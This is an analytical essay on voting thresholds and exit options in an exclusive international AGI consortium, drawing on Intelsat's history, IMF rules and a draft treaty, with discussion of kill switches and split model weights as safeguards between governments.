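The committee made ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast, so the United States could pass or block them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and the charges to users, needed votes from any members totaling at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, this margin fell to 8.5 points for the type of satellite in the first global system and for some budgets, contracts and launches.

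| | At the start | With newcomers at their maximum |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| All other votes | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| Needed for important decisions | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Needed after 60 days, on some of them | 69.5 | 59.1 |

The founders fitted these figures closely to the membership. The European members had 30.5 percent of the votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent. The European members could therefore block an important decision by voting together, but after 60 days the United States could pass some of these decisions with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan. Once newcomers had joined, those three countries' combined share fell slightly below 8.5 percent, so the United States needed at least one more partner.

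A threshold tied to the largest member's vote protects that member's veto better than a fixed threshold does. At the IMF, the United States had to bargain to raise the threshold from 80 to 85 percent when its share of the vote shrank. Under Intelsat's interim rule, the threshold for important decisions moved with the American share, so the United States would have kept its veto over them with any share above 43.75 percent. Forethought adds that Intelsat's committee made most decisions unanimously, so the formal rules mattered mainly as a background to bargaining.

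### A monopoly without a written ban

The 1964 treaty did not forbid rival systems. According to Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, European governments wanted the right to build their own satellites when their national interest required it, and the issue almost stopped the negotiations. The negotiators settled it with a reference to a "single" system in the preamble, a promise to renegotiate after about five years, and spoken assurances that members would use only Intelsat's satellites.

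The United States had kept an exception for itself in domestic law. In the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, as reproduced in the U.S. Code (2004), Congress stated that it did not intend to rule out additional satellite systems "required in the national interest", words that an American president used in 1984.

American control of rockets did more than the preamble to keep Intelsat exclusive. In 1965 a presidential memorandum barred launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States, and Europe had no launcher of its own until Ariane in 1979. The Soviet Union could launch satellites, but its rival system, Intersputnik, remained small. American regulators also protected Intelsat from competition from undersea cables. Rein and Frank (1989), in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, describe a rule that made American carriers activate one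 satellite circuit for every cable circuit they wanted to use.

Meanwhile, the technical argument for a monopoly weakened. In 1964 the system might still have needed 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, with ground stations around the world to track them. After Intelsat's first satellite succeeded in a geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, three satellites were enough to cover the globe. Schwartz says this reduced the need for worldwide cooperation and made the case for a single system rest more on economics.

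### The rules of 1973

In the 1969 to 1971 talks on a permanent treaty, the United States asked members to promise explicitly not to establish or use other satellites for international public services. France led the opposition. It and its allies feared for their sovereignty over communications and thought that too many of Intelsat's contracts went to American firms. The United States had also weakened its own case by proposing separate satellites for its domestic traffic.

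The result was the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in February 1973. Votes on Intelsat's Board of Governors depended on how much each member used the system, mostly for international services. Domestic calls across the high seas also counted, so calls between Hawaii and the mainland still added to the United States' vote. But no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the total, and any excess was split equally among the other governors.

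The Board could pass an important proposal with two-thirds of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their weight. A member with 40 percent of the votes could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed at least three other governors to block a proposal under both rules, and at least three to pass one.

Decisions about rivals went to a different body, the Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed two thirds of those voting. The Assembly also voted on amendments, which then had to be ratified either by two thirds of the states, together holding two thirds of the investment shares, or by 85 percent of the states regardless of their shares. The second route let members amend the agreement without a large investor's consent, whereas the IMF's 85 percent threshold gives a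 large contributor a veto. Amendments also had to come into force within eighteen months of the Assembly's approval, which limited how long members could delay ratification.

The United States could have blocked the new treaty, which needed acceptance by two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the quotas, because it still held more than half of the quotas. It nevertheless accepted a treaty that reduced its votes. Forethought explains this by a promise the United States made in 1964 to renegotiate, in exchange for a quick agreement on favourable terms while its technical lead was greatest. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or permit them, which made its blocking share less useful.

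### The economic-harm test

Article XIV of the 1973 treaty let members use separate satellites, under conditions that depended on the purpose. For domestic services, a member only had to consult the Board about radio interference and orbital positions. For international public services, Article XIV(d) required it to consult the Assembly as well, "to avoid significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly had six months to give its findings in the form of recommendations. Schwartz reports that Intelsat, the American government and the companies that wanted to compete all agreed that the recommendations were not binding.

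The treaty never defined significant harm. According to the FCC, the American communications regulator, the negotiators chose "significant" as a compromise between "any" and "substantial". Intelsat judged requests case by case, looking mainly at how much traffic a new system would take from it. It approved a European system partly because most of the traffic would otherwise have gone over land lines, and an Indonesian-led one partly because connecting remote islands through Intelsat would have cost too much. Schwartz counts six separate international systems that members had cleared since 1973. As of 1989, Rein and Frank could find no request that Intelsat had disapproved.

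Intelsat's exclusivity had therefore weakened before any private company competed with it across an ocean. The test also protected only Intelsat's income and did not address whether a single system was still worth having, which was the question on which governments disagreed. An AI consortium that copied Article XIV(d) would judge outside developers by how much money they might cost it, so a safe competitor could fail the test and a dangerous one with few customers could pass.

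### The American decision of 1984

Orion Satellite Corporation was the first to apply for a licence to compete with Intelsat, on 11 March 1983. By the end of May 1984, four more companies had submitted applications that the FCC went on to consider. The last of these companies to apply was Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat).

By then the United States did not have enough votes to control the outcome. Comsat, the company that represented it, had the largest share of votes on Intelsat's Board, but *The New Cable-TV Act* puts that share at 24 percent, too small to block even the weighted two-thirds vote. In the Assembly, the United States had one vote among more than a hundred.

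In his *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* of 28 November 1984, Reagan (1984) determined that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". Under the memorandum, the United States would consult Intelsat about the systems it licensed, but the policy itself did not depend on Intelsat's answer.

In July 1985 the FCC conditionally approved three applications. Each licensee had to find at least one foreign government willing to authorise its service and join the consultation with Intelsat. Rivals also had to stay out of the public telephone network, which the administration expected to shield 90 percent of Intelsat's revenue from direct competition.

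The regulator then adopted its own definition, under which Intelsat would suffer significant harm only if its long-run revenue was too low to pay investors what they could earn without risk. For example, if government bonds paid 8 percent and investments as risky as Intelsat paid 12, a return of 10 percent would mean some harm to Intelsat, but not significant harm. Intelsat's Director General had proposed more detailed criteria, but the United States opposed fixed numerical tests, and the Board did not adopt his proposal at its June 1985 meeting. The clause's vagueness suited the United States, which wanted to license rivals and could decide for itself whether it had complied.

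A study in the same proceeding advised the government to negotiate abroad before it issued licences. The FCC replied that it saw no danger in licensing first, since other governments remained free to choose their own policies. Rein and Frank, whose law firm had produced that study and represented Comsat, argued that the treaty obliged members to support a single global system. They wrote that if circumstances had changed, the United States could leave the treaty, but it could not stay and reinterpret its obligations. This is a serious legal argument, but the treaty's text weakens it, because the members had considered an explicit ban and replaced it with a duty to consult.

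American courts sometimes protected Intelsat more than its members did. In 1987 Intelsat's Assembly cleared a plan to carry traffic between the United States and Jamaica on an American domestic satellite. The next year a federal appeals court set aside the FCC's licence for the plan because the agency had justified it only by Intelsat's higher price.

PanAmSat put the first private international satellite into orbit in 1988, on a European Ariane rocket. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened the same year, and American regulators stopped requiring carriers to divide their traffic between cables and satellites. The regulators relaxed the limits on rival satellites more slowly. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* says the remaining restrictions were due to lapse in January 1997.

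### From competition to privatisation

By the late 1990s Intelsat was one competitor among several, and the wealthier members had lost interest in keeping it as an intergovernmental body. Forethought gives two reasons. Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices, and its rule of equal charges extended those cuts to poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War had also made the United States much less interested in using satellite services to win over those countries.

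Congress passed the ORBIT Act in 2000 to create a fully competitive world market by fully privatising Intelsat, according to the FCC's *Availability of INTELSAT Space Segment Capacity to Users and Service Providers* (2000). The act set conditions for privatisation and required the FCC to restrict Intelsat's business in the United States if Intelsat did not meet them. Although Congress could not amend the treaty, it could threaten Intelsat's access to the US market, which Intelsat badly needed.

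The members had to agree to privatisation because the treaty made Intelsat the owner of the satellites. The Assembly approved the change in November 2000, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

| Step | Who decided | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single system, 1964 | founding governments | each consented by signing |
| Ban on launching rivals, 1965 | United States | unilateral |
| 40 percent cap and procedure for separate systems, 1973 | interim members | two thirds of states with two thirds of quotas |
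| Clearance of regional systems, from the 1970s | Assembly | two thirds of states voting; advisory only |
| Decision to allow private rivals, 1984 | American president | unilateral, with a duty to consult |
| First conditional licences, 1985 | American regulator | unilateral, but each needed a foreign partner |
| ORBIT Act, 2000 | Congress | unilateral |
| Privatisation, 2000–2001 | Assembly | two thirds of states voting |

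The members voted on the framework in 1973 and on Intelsat's own future in 2000. Between those votes, the United States alone decided to let private companies compete. The other members could have recommended against each new system, but Rein and Frank found no case where they did. The members may have thought the harm small, or seen no point in a recommendation that the United States had already said it might not follow.

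### Exit as an alternative to voting

A member that cannot win a vote, or does not want to hold one, may still get what it wants by no longer cooperating. Political scientists call this "exit", though it does not have to mean leaving the organisation. A large funder can license rivals at home, withhold its money or leave.

The United States chose the first of these and remained Intelsat's largest member. It kept its votes and its access to the satellites while its companies prepared to compete. It could do this because it had jurisdiction over the companies and many of the customers, and held the power to license the companies.

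Intelsat's treaties made withholding money less attractive. Under the 1964 agreement, a member could decline to pay its share of any spending above the first $200 million, but other members could pay instead and take over the corresponding part of its quota. Under the 1973 treaty, a member that was three months late with a capital contribution automatically lost its rights, and after another three months the others could treat it as having left. These rules work only if the remaining members can replace the money, so they are a weaker deterrent to a member that pays half the budget.

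Complete withdrawal took three months under both treaties. Under the 1973 treaty, a member lost its votes as soon as it gave notice but still owed its share of existing commitments. Withdrawal would have freed the United States from even the duty to consult, but the country would also have lost its influence over a system that its own carriers used.

Keynes's warning that a high threshold also restrains its sponsor has much less force for a government with a good exit option. In the earlier four-member example, an 85 percent threshold gave member A a veto but made its own proposals hard to pass. But if A can license developers at home, it doesn't need to pass a proposal to end exclusivity, because it can vote no to keep exclusivity or issue a licence to end it.

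Smaller members rarely have that choice. Groups of smaller Intelsat members could launch regional satellites, but few could have built a system to compete across the Atlantic. In an AI consortium, a member without data centres or leading companies would have no leverage beyond its vote.

Intelsat is also evidence that the largest funder will not always defend a monopoly. The United States designed Intelsat's monopoly and argued for it for twenty years, but by 1984 the US share had fallen by more than half and American companies wanted to enter the market. American AI companies would have a stronger case than the satellite applicants of 1983, who had only plans, because they would already own chips that exclusivity prevented them from using for frontier training.

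### How far the precedent applies to AI

The most obvious difference is the stakes. Licensing a satellite too early might have cost Intelsat revenue, but the government could have tightened the conditions later, whereas licensing a frontier AI developer too early might produce a dangerous system that nobody could recall. The other members would have more reason to punish an exit and might cut off trade or chips, while Intelsat's members could only issue a recommendation.

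Forethought argues that AGI's greater benefits should make an agreement easier to reach, because even a small share would be worth an enormous amount to an ally. That is plausible when members are founding the consortium, but the same benefits would later increase the reward for leaving, particularly for a member that expected to build the technology alone and keep most of the gains.

The 1973 treaty did not apply to satellites used solely for national security, and armed forces ran their own networks alongside Intelsat. This did little damage to the commercial monopoly because those networks carried military traffic. A military laboratory that trained a frontier model, however, could adapt it for civilian work because the model would be general-purpose. An AI treaty with the same exemption would let its strongest members end exclusivity in secret, but they might never sign a treaty without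 it.

Satellite companies also needed the cooperation of at least one foreign government for every new route, because the FCC could license an American satellite but not a ground station in France. An AI company, by contrast, can train a frontier model and sell it within one country. In this respect, a large member could leave an AI consortium more easily than the United States could open up satellite communications.

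Chip supply works in the opposite direction. In the 1960s the United States needed no ally's technology to build or launch a satellite. For AI it depends on TSMC in Taiwan for chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Forethought treats this dependence as a source of bargaining power for allies, and it could deter an American exit too. If the United States started with 72 percent of the world's AI compute and received no new chips, while everyone else's capacity grew 3.3-fold in a year, its share would fall to

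72 ÷ (72 + 28 × 3.3) = 44 percent.

It would still have enough compute to train frontier systems during that year, so a chip embargo would punish a quick decision only slowly. Its suppliers might not impose one at all, because Taiwan relies on American military support and TSMC on American customers. Forethought also notes that American dependence on these suppliers could end if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it had enough chips to develop AGI. Intelsat's protection from rivals likewise depended partly on control of scarce rocket technology, and Europe acquired its own rockets within fifteen years of the founding treaty.

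## The voting rules in a draft treaty for an AGI consortium

In January 2026 Forethought published a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", one of the few proposals that set voting rules for an exclusive AI developer. The draft allocates votes by equity, and the United States holds 52 percent. Nothing can pass without the United States. On a plain reading, the United States could also open frontier development to outsiders without any other member's vote. The author labels the draft work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

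### Who holds the equity

The nine founders would be the United States and eight allies. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the chip supply chain.

| Holder | Share of equity (percent) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15 | yes |
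| Countries in good standing | 10 | unclear |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23 | countries yes, companies and individuals no |

A country is in good standing if it stays outside the consortium but verifiably obeys the consortium's training limit and doesn't attack its members. These countries would share ten points of equity free of charge, half divided equally and half by population. Since votes follow equity, the ten points should carry votes. But the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members receive, which suggests that they don't.

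Founders invest in proportion to their equity. If every investor pays the same price per point, the holders of the 90 investor points cover the whole cost, and the United States, with 52 of those points, pays 58 percent of it.

The draft treaty does not make Taiwan a founder, in order to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could buy equity under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses at the World Trade Organization, and perhaps get a lower price in return for providing chip factories.

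The draft does not divide the 15 points among the eight smaller founders. An equal split would give each of them almost 2. A split by GDP would give New Zealand about 0.2, too little for a seat on the board of governors, which requires more than 1 percent of the investment.

### When the United States can reach two thirds alone

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass or block them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. The other holders have at most 48 points between them, so they can't pass either kind of decision without the United States.

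If all equity holders vote, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The eight other founders hold 15 points between them, which brings the founders' total to 67 percent, a third of a point more than they need. They can therefore outvote everyone else only if practically all of them agree.

But the United States could make major decisions alone whenever everyone else's voting equity came to 26 points or less, because its 52 points would then be at least two thirds of the votes (52 ÷ 78 = 2/3). The other founders and the countries in good standing hold 25 points, so the United States would keep this power until other countries had bought more than one point. Companies could preserve it by buying 22 of the 23 points for sale, because their equity carries no votes. If the countries in good standing didn't vote either, companies would need to buy only 12.

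| Situation | Points that vote | American share of votes (percent) | Further points it needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23 points; good-standing equity votes | 100 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| Countries buy all 23 points; good-standing equity doesn't vote | 90 | 57.8 | 8 |
| Companies buy 22 points and countries 1; good-standing equity votes | 78 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Companies buy 12 points and countries 11; good-standing equity doesn't vote | 78 | 66.7 | 0 |
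| Nobody has bought yet; good-standing equity votes | 77 | 67.5 | 0 |
| Nobody has bought yet; good-standing equity doesn't vote | 67 | 77.6 | 0 |

(The last two rows assume that unsold equity doesn't count. They also describe the result if companies buy all 23 points.)

Forethought's draft lets companies invest, to raise more capital and win private-sector support, but keeps them off the board to make the project more legitimate. Each percentage point of equity that goes to a company instead of a country raises the American share of the votes. The draft lists excluding a willing member as a major decision, but not when equity is sold or how much each buyer is offered, so the United States might be able to decide both by simple majority.

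The founders could avoid this problem by requiring two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes, much as the IMF counts its special majorities against total voting power. The United States would then always need 14.7 points from others. But non-voting equity would have the same effect as a vote against. If companies held all 23 points and the countries in good standing had no votes, a major decision would need the support of nearly every founder.

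As a second safeguard, the main text of Forethought's note also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule. If only the nine founders have votes, the United States has 78 percent of them and decides everything under the appendix. The rule in the main text means that it also needs the agreement of five of its eight partners for major decisions. If those eight voted by coin toss, at least five would agree in 93 of 256 cases, so the American chance of passing a major decision would fall from 100 to 36 percent.

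The count of founders also gives the small members power. Each partner's vote would decide the result in 35 of the 256 possible combinations of the other founders' votes. That is an absolute Banzhaf power of 14 percent, compared with zero without the count, and it would be the same for New Zealand as for Japan. Any four founders could block a major decision, whatever their equity. The United States would keep its veto, because the others could not reach two thirds of the votes on their own.

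The draft treaty is meant to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. One of the major decisions concerns limits on the AI's instructions, including a rule that the AI must not be loyal to one country or person. If the founders had signed the appendix as written and the United States held two thirds of the votes, the United States could by itself remove that rule.

### What each form of opening would need

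The draft lists three ways of opening the monopoly as major decisions but omits the two that would be easiest to present as technical decisions.

| Form of opening | Listed as a major decision? | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the treaty to end the ban | yes | two thirds |
| Releasing a model's weights | yes | two thirds |
| Passing technology to private companies | yes | two thirds |
| Raising the compute limit | no | simple majority |
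| Approving an outside training run | no | simple majority |
| Dissolving the consortium | no | unclear; two thirds if members treat it as an amendment |

Members would promise not to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model outside the consortium unless the consortium approves and they accept oversight. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Even an approved model would not be allowed to gain the most sensitive ability, automating a meaningful part of AI research, and inspectors would check that it wasn't doing so.

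Raising the limit would go much further, because a developer training below it needs neither approval nor oversight. An increase to 10³⁰ FLOP, for example, would free every smaller run from both. The draft leaves changes to the limit "up to Intelsat for AGI" and mentions no special majority. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could raise the limit and end exclusivity in practice while the treaty's ban remained in force. It could also let the limit loosen as algorithms improved by blocking any reduction, since the other members have at most 48 percent.

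Their one counterargument is that raising the limit counts as a major decision, because the list of major decisions begins with "include" and so is open-ended, and a large enough increase has the same effect as an amendment. But the shorter list in the main text also leaves out the limit, and the draft doesn't assign anyone to classify disputed decisions. If the board settled the question by an ordinary vote, the United States would win.

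The omission is probably an oversight. The author thinks that most of the benefit of an international project comes from a monopoly, in law or in fact, together with a check on the leading country. If the United States could end the monopoly alone, that would defeat the purpose of the monopoly and weaken the check. The founders could fix this by adding the limit and outside approvals to the list and keeping the count of founders. The United States would still run the consortium's daily business.

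Enforcement is harder to fix because it is a major decision, and the draft does not stop a member from voting on its own case. If the United States let an American company train above the limit without approval, the other members could not authorise a penalty without American votes. A smaller member would have too few votes to block a penalty against itself.

### Why the author gives the United States a majority

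The author's main reason is feasibility. The United States leads in AI and could develop AGI without partners, so the likely alternative is American domination with no formal foreign influence. A treaty that gives allies a say in a few important decisions would improve on that. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that letting the United States "call the shots day to day" would keep bureaucracy from slowing the project.

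The United States would gain by sharing costs, recruiting foreign researchers and securing its chip supply. The allies could also threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or to sell them to China. The author doubts that these threats need to be very credible, because the treaty requires so little of the United States. For the same reason, the treaty would probably do little to restrain the United States, which is a drawback for the allies.

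Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains the choice of fixed, weighted votes. With one vote per country, each of about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain control by increasing its population, which might become easy if digital people counted as citizens. According to the note, fixed weights prevent this but could become very disproportionate over time.

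Forethought's survey of precedents, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), tentatively concludes that Western allies would accept weighted voting. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they hold about 3 and 1 percent of the votes. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, seems to have refused weighted votes and lost the United States as a member. This evidence is thin, because the survey took about twenty hours and much of it came from conversations with language models.

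The same survey includes a counterexample, the international fusion project ITER, which also has weighted votes. Its largest member, the European Union, has about 45 percent of the votes, against 10 percent for any other member. The EU therefore lacks a majority, and amendments and changes to cost sharing need unanimity. The United States and China both joined on those terms. ITER shows that the largest funder of a costly technology project can do without a majority. It doesn't prove that the United States would accept less than half the votes in an AGI consortium, because neither the United States nor China dominates fusion as the United States dominates AI.

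The feasibility argument also supports an American veto better than it supports giving the United States 52 percent of the votes. Vetoing major decisions takes just over a third of the votes. The other 18 or so percentage points let the United States pass ordinary decisions alone. That power is useful for hiring staff or buying chips, but it is much harder to defend for changing the compute limit.

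Forethought's author accepts that the list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control. Since writing the note, the author has become more hesitant about the idea of an international project, partly because they increasingly expect that ordinary commercial incentives might make AI systems safe enough.

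### A temporary treaty with an uncertain end

The draft treaty is an interim arrangement. Members promise to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the consortium developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

The draft defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met that definition. The draft does not require a special majority to appoint the committee, so the United States might choose the people whose decision would start the five-year countdown.

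Forethought copied the idea of renegotiating the treaty from Intelsat, whose founders made the same promise. The proposal's author expects people to design better institutions after more thought and with AGI's help, so fixing the rules permanently beforehand would be a mistake. That is a sensible reason to make the treaty temporary, but a weak reason to wait until five years after AGI to renegotiate it. *AGI and World Government* warns that the first project to build AGI might soon gain overwhelming power over everyone else. If that happened, the members would renegotiate after the balance of power between them had changed.

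The allies would also have less to bargain with once the project no longer needed their chip supplies. Intelsat's other members still controlled their own ground stations when they renegotiated in 1969. The AI allies would want to negotiate before AGI, while the consortium still depended on them.

The draft gives no voting rule for the definitive arrangements. It also does not specify what would happen if the members failed to agree, such as whether the interim votes would continue, the consortium would dissolve or the ban on outside training would lapse.

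### Kill switches and divided weights

A government that lost a vote could ignore it. A particular concern in the Forethought paper is that the United States might seize the data centres after the consortium had created AGI. The main text therefore proposes kill switches and divided model weights as physical safeguards. The appendix includes neither, though it puts half of the consortium's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries.

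Leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to the kill switches. If any one of them could shut everything down, each would have a veto over the project's continued operation, and the author doubts that the United States would accept this. In a milder variant, each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share. If each founder's chips were on its own territory, the allies could destroy half of the compute and the United States would keep the rest.

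A shared off switch would avoid giving every member a veto. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one in which each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, where the machines keep running only while they receive enough messages. If nine founders took part and the machines needed six messages, any four founders could stop them by staying silent, but if the machines needed only four messages, it would take six founders. The host could not defeat the switch by cutting the cable, because the machines would stop without the messages.

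The American government could still tamper with the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four. They regard a complete shutdown of a monitored facility as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. But they examine technical feasibility, not sovereignty. If the data centre were in the United States, the government could keep foreign inspectors away from that point or turn the power back on.

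Building the switch into the chips would make tampering harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a design that puts up to 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block tracks an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and the owner can renew it only with a valid licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

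But no working prototype of such a system exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years to put it into enough machines. A consortium that began today could therefore wait five and a half to eight years for it. Ansari also argues that the realistic aim is hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. With such hardware, the allies would learn if the United States had disabled the switches, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

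Kill switches also cover only the consortium's own machines. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and much of it would remain outside the project. A government that had copied the weights could run the model on those chips after its partners had shut down the shared data centres.

Divided weights are meant to prevent that copying. The consortium would encrypt its models and distribute the parts, so that nobody could decrypt them without six of the nine founders. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. Let *s* be the secret key that unlocks the weights. A computer picks five random numbers and forms

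*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

The first founder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Any six of these values determine the whole curve and therefore the key, which is *f*(0). Five values reveal nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through all five. (In practice the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

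This gives every founder one share of the key, while the board weights votes by equity. Six allies could therefore decrypt a model without the United States and release its weights despite the American veto. Together they would hold only about 11 percent of the equity if the founders split the 15 points equally.

The founders could match the key to the vote by giving the United States four shares and each of its eight allies one, and requiring nine of the twelve. The eight allies together would be one share short, and the United States would need five of them. The United States also needs five allies to meet the required count of founders when it already has two thirds of the votes.

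Neither version protects weights while a computer is using them. A data centre must ordinarily decrypt the weights to run or train a model, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them. A model in training is especially exposed because its weights keep changing, and a defecting government would most want the newest model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that hardware built to guard weights could make theft substantially harder but isn't a complete solution.

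Other methods would avoid assembling the whole model in one place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes splitting a model so that each party holds different parameters, or splitting every parameter into shares and computing on the shares jointly. The first method would let a party stop the model by withholding its part. But researchers had done relatively little work on such shared control by 2024, and joint computation between distant data centres would probably be far too slow for frontier training.

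The consortium might also limit what a government could do with a data centre it had seized, by filling some sites with chips that can run models but not train them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a determined owner could probably adapt today's specialised chips for training, so manufacturers would have to design new ones to be bad at it.

These safeguards would make an American takeover of the monopoly slower, harder and more obvious, but they would do little to stop the United States from ending the monopoly. If the American government licensed its own companies to develop frontier AI, as it licensed Intelsat's competitors, those companies could use their own chips and train their own models. The allies could shut down the shared data centres in protest, but that would only remove the licensed companies' main competitor.

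### Two plans that do not weight votes by government equity

The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues proposes a partnership of middle powers that would compete with American and Chinese developers. The partnership would have no monopoly, so it would not need a vote to let others in, but its members would still have to decide how widely to share their own models. The blueprint leaves this choice to the founders, who could license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly or combine these options.

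The blueprint gives no voting rule for that choice. It recommends "agile" governance, in which member states oversee appointed leaders who can act without waiting for consensus. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and get licences and access in proportion. The blueprint cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a precedent for proportional contributions. Forethought's survey lists CERN among the organisations that decide by majority rather than weighted vote. A partnership modelled on CERN could give large funders more access to its AI without giving them more votes on releasing it.

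Scher and colleagues separate payment from votes differently. Members of their executive council pay into the regular budget on an agreed scale, but each has the same veto, however much it pays.

Abecassis and colleagues expect that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold technology from everyone else. That may be true if the partnership's leaders can share a model unless the members object. But if sharing a model required a supermajority, the same differences would make sharing harder.

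Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies. Investors around the world would buy the shares, and a host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies. No company would have exclusivity if there were several, but if there were only one, the host government could forbid unlicensed competitors and press other countries to do the same.

Shareholders' votes would depend on the class of their shares as well as the number they held. Bostrom gives an example with three classes, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued a million shares of the first class and a thousand of the third, holders of the third class would have about 0.1% of the shares and half of the votes. Governments that wanted a wide range of investors could therefore sell rights to most of the profits abroad and keep control at home, or reserve the shares with more votes for countries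 that accepted common safety rules.

Bostrom calls the result a "dual veto structure", because a step goes ahead only if both the company and the host government favour it. Releasing the company's weights would require both to agree, but the government could license a competitor without asking the shareholders. Investors might object that they had paid for a share in a monopoly, and the government would have promised to respect their property. But no majority of shares, however large, could preserve exclusivity once the government had decided to end it, or end it while the government still refused to license competitors.

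Readers of the proposal objected that it would give founders and early investors enormous wealth and influence. One wanted existing stakes heavily diluted so that a few early holders could not dominate the votes. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against taking property from people who invested under the existing rules, and that governments could tax very large gains instead. Such a tax would reduce the early investors' profits but not their votes.

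## Whether exclusivity ends or continues when no vote passes

A member with a blocking share can secure whatever outcome the treaty sets for when no proposal passes. In most of the examples so far, exclusivity continues until members vote to end it, so such a member can preserve it. A treaty could instead contain a sunset clause, under which exclusivity expires on a fixed date unless members vote to renew it. The same member could then end exclusivity by blocking renewal.

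The table applies both default rules to the four-member consortium, where A holds 40 percent of the votes, B 25, C 20 and D 15. It gives the chances that exclusivity survives if every member votes by coin toss.

| Threshold | Who can decide alone under either rule | Exclusivity survives a vote if it continues by default | Exclusivity survives a vote if it expires by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | nobody | 1/2 | 1/2 |
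| 67 percent | A | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 85 percent | A, B or C | 7/8 | 1/8 |

The default matters more as the voting threshold rises. With a simple majority, it makes no difference as long as everyone votes, because one side always has enough votes to win. At 67 percent, A alone can block a vote, which keeps exclusivity under the first rule and ends it under the second. At 85 percent, A, B and C can each do this alone.

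Repeated votes widen the gap. Suppose each member has a 90 percent chance of favouring exclusivity in any year, independently of the others and of its own earlier votes. At an 85 percent threshold, A, B and C must all agree to a renewal, which happens 73 percent of the time (0.9³). Exclusivity would survive five annual renewals only 21 percent of the time (0.729⁵). If exclusivity instead continued by default and members voted each year on ending it, it would survive all five votes 99.5 percent of the time. Real governments change their minds less often than this, so the gap would be smaller, but a sunset clause with a high threshold and frequent renewals could end a monopoly that nearly every member wanted to keep.

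### How existing agreements set their defaults

The New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), the IMF's standing credit line, expire unless the IMF renews them. The IMF's *New Arrangements to Borrow* set one period to end on 31 December 2025 and required a decision on renewal at least twelve months earlier. The IMF's *Renewal of and Modifications to the New Arrangements to Borrow* (2024) proposed renewing them for another five years, to the end of 2030.

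The Executive Board can renew the NAB by a simple majority of votes cast, and it can change most of the terms at the same time. Changing those terms during a period also requires the agreement of lenders that provide 85 percent of the credit. The United States and Japan can therefore each block an amendment during a period but not the same amendment at renewal. A lender that dislikes the renewed terms can leave by giving notice six months before the old period ends; otherwise it stays in. By contrast, an IMF member that doesn't respond to a proposed amendment to the Articles is treated as having refused it.

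The plan to shrink the NAB has a different default. It changes every lender's credit line, and the NAB's rules require each lender's consent to a change in its own line, so any of the 40 lenders could have blocked the plan. To prevent this, the IMF added a rule that the plan can take effect for the lenders that have consented once they provide 90 percent of the credit. At the deadline, the change lapses for any lender that has not consented. A small lender cannot hold up the rest under this rule, but the two holdouts of October 2025 could, because together they provided 16.1 percent of the credit.

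A consortium could use a similar clause to end its exclusivity. Once members with 90 percent of the votes had agreed, outside development would become legal in their countries and stay banned in those that refused. A holdout that wanted to protect its profits would lose them anyway, but one that sincerely feared a dangerous system would get little protection from a ban that applied only within its own borders.

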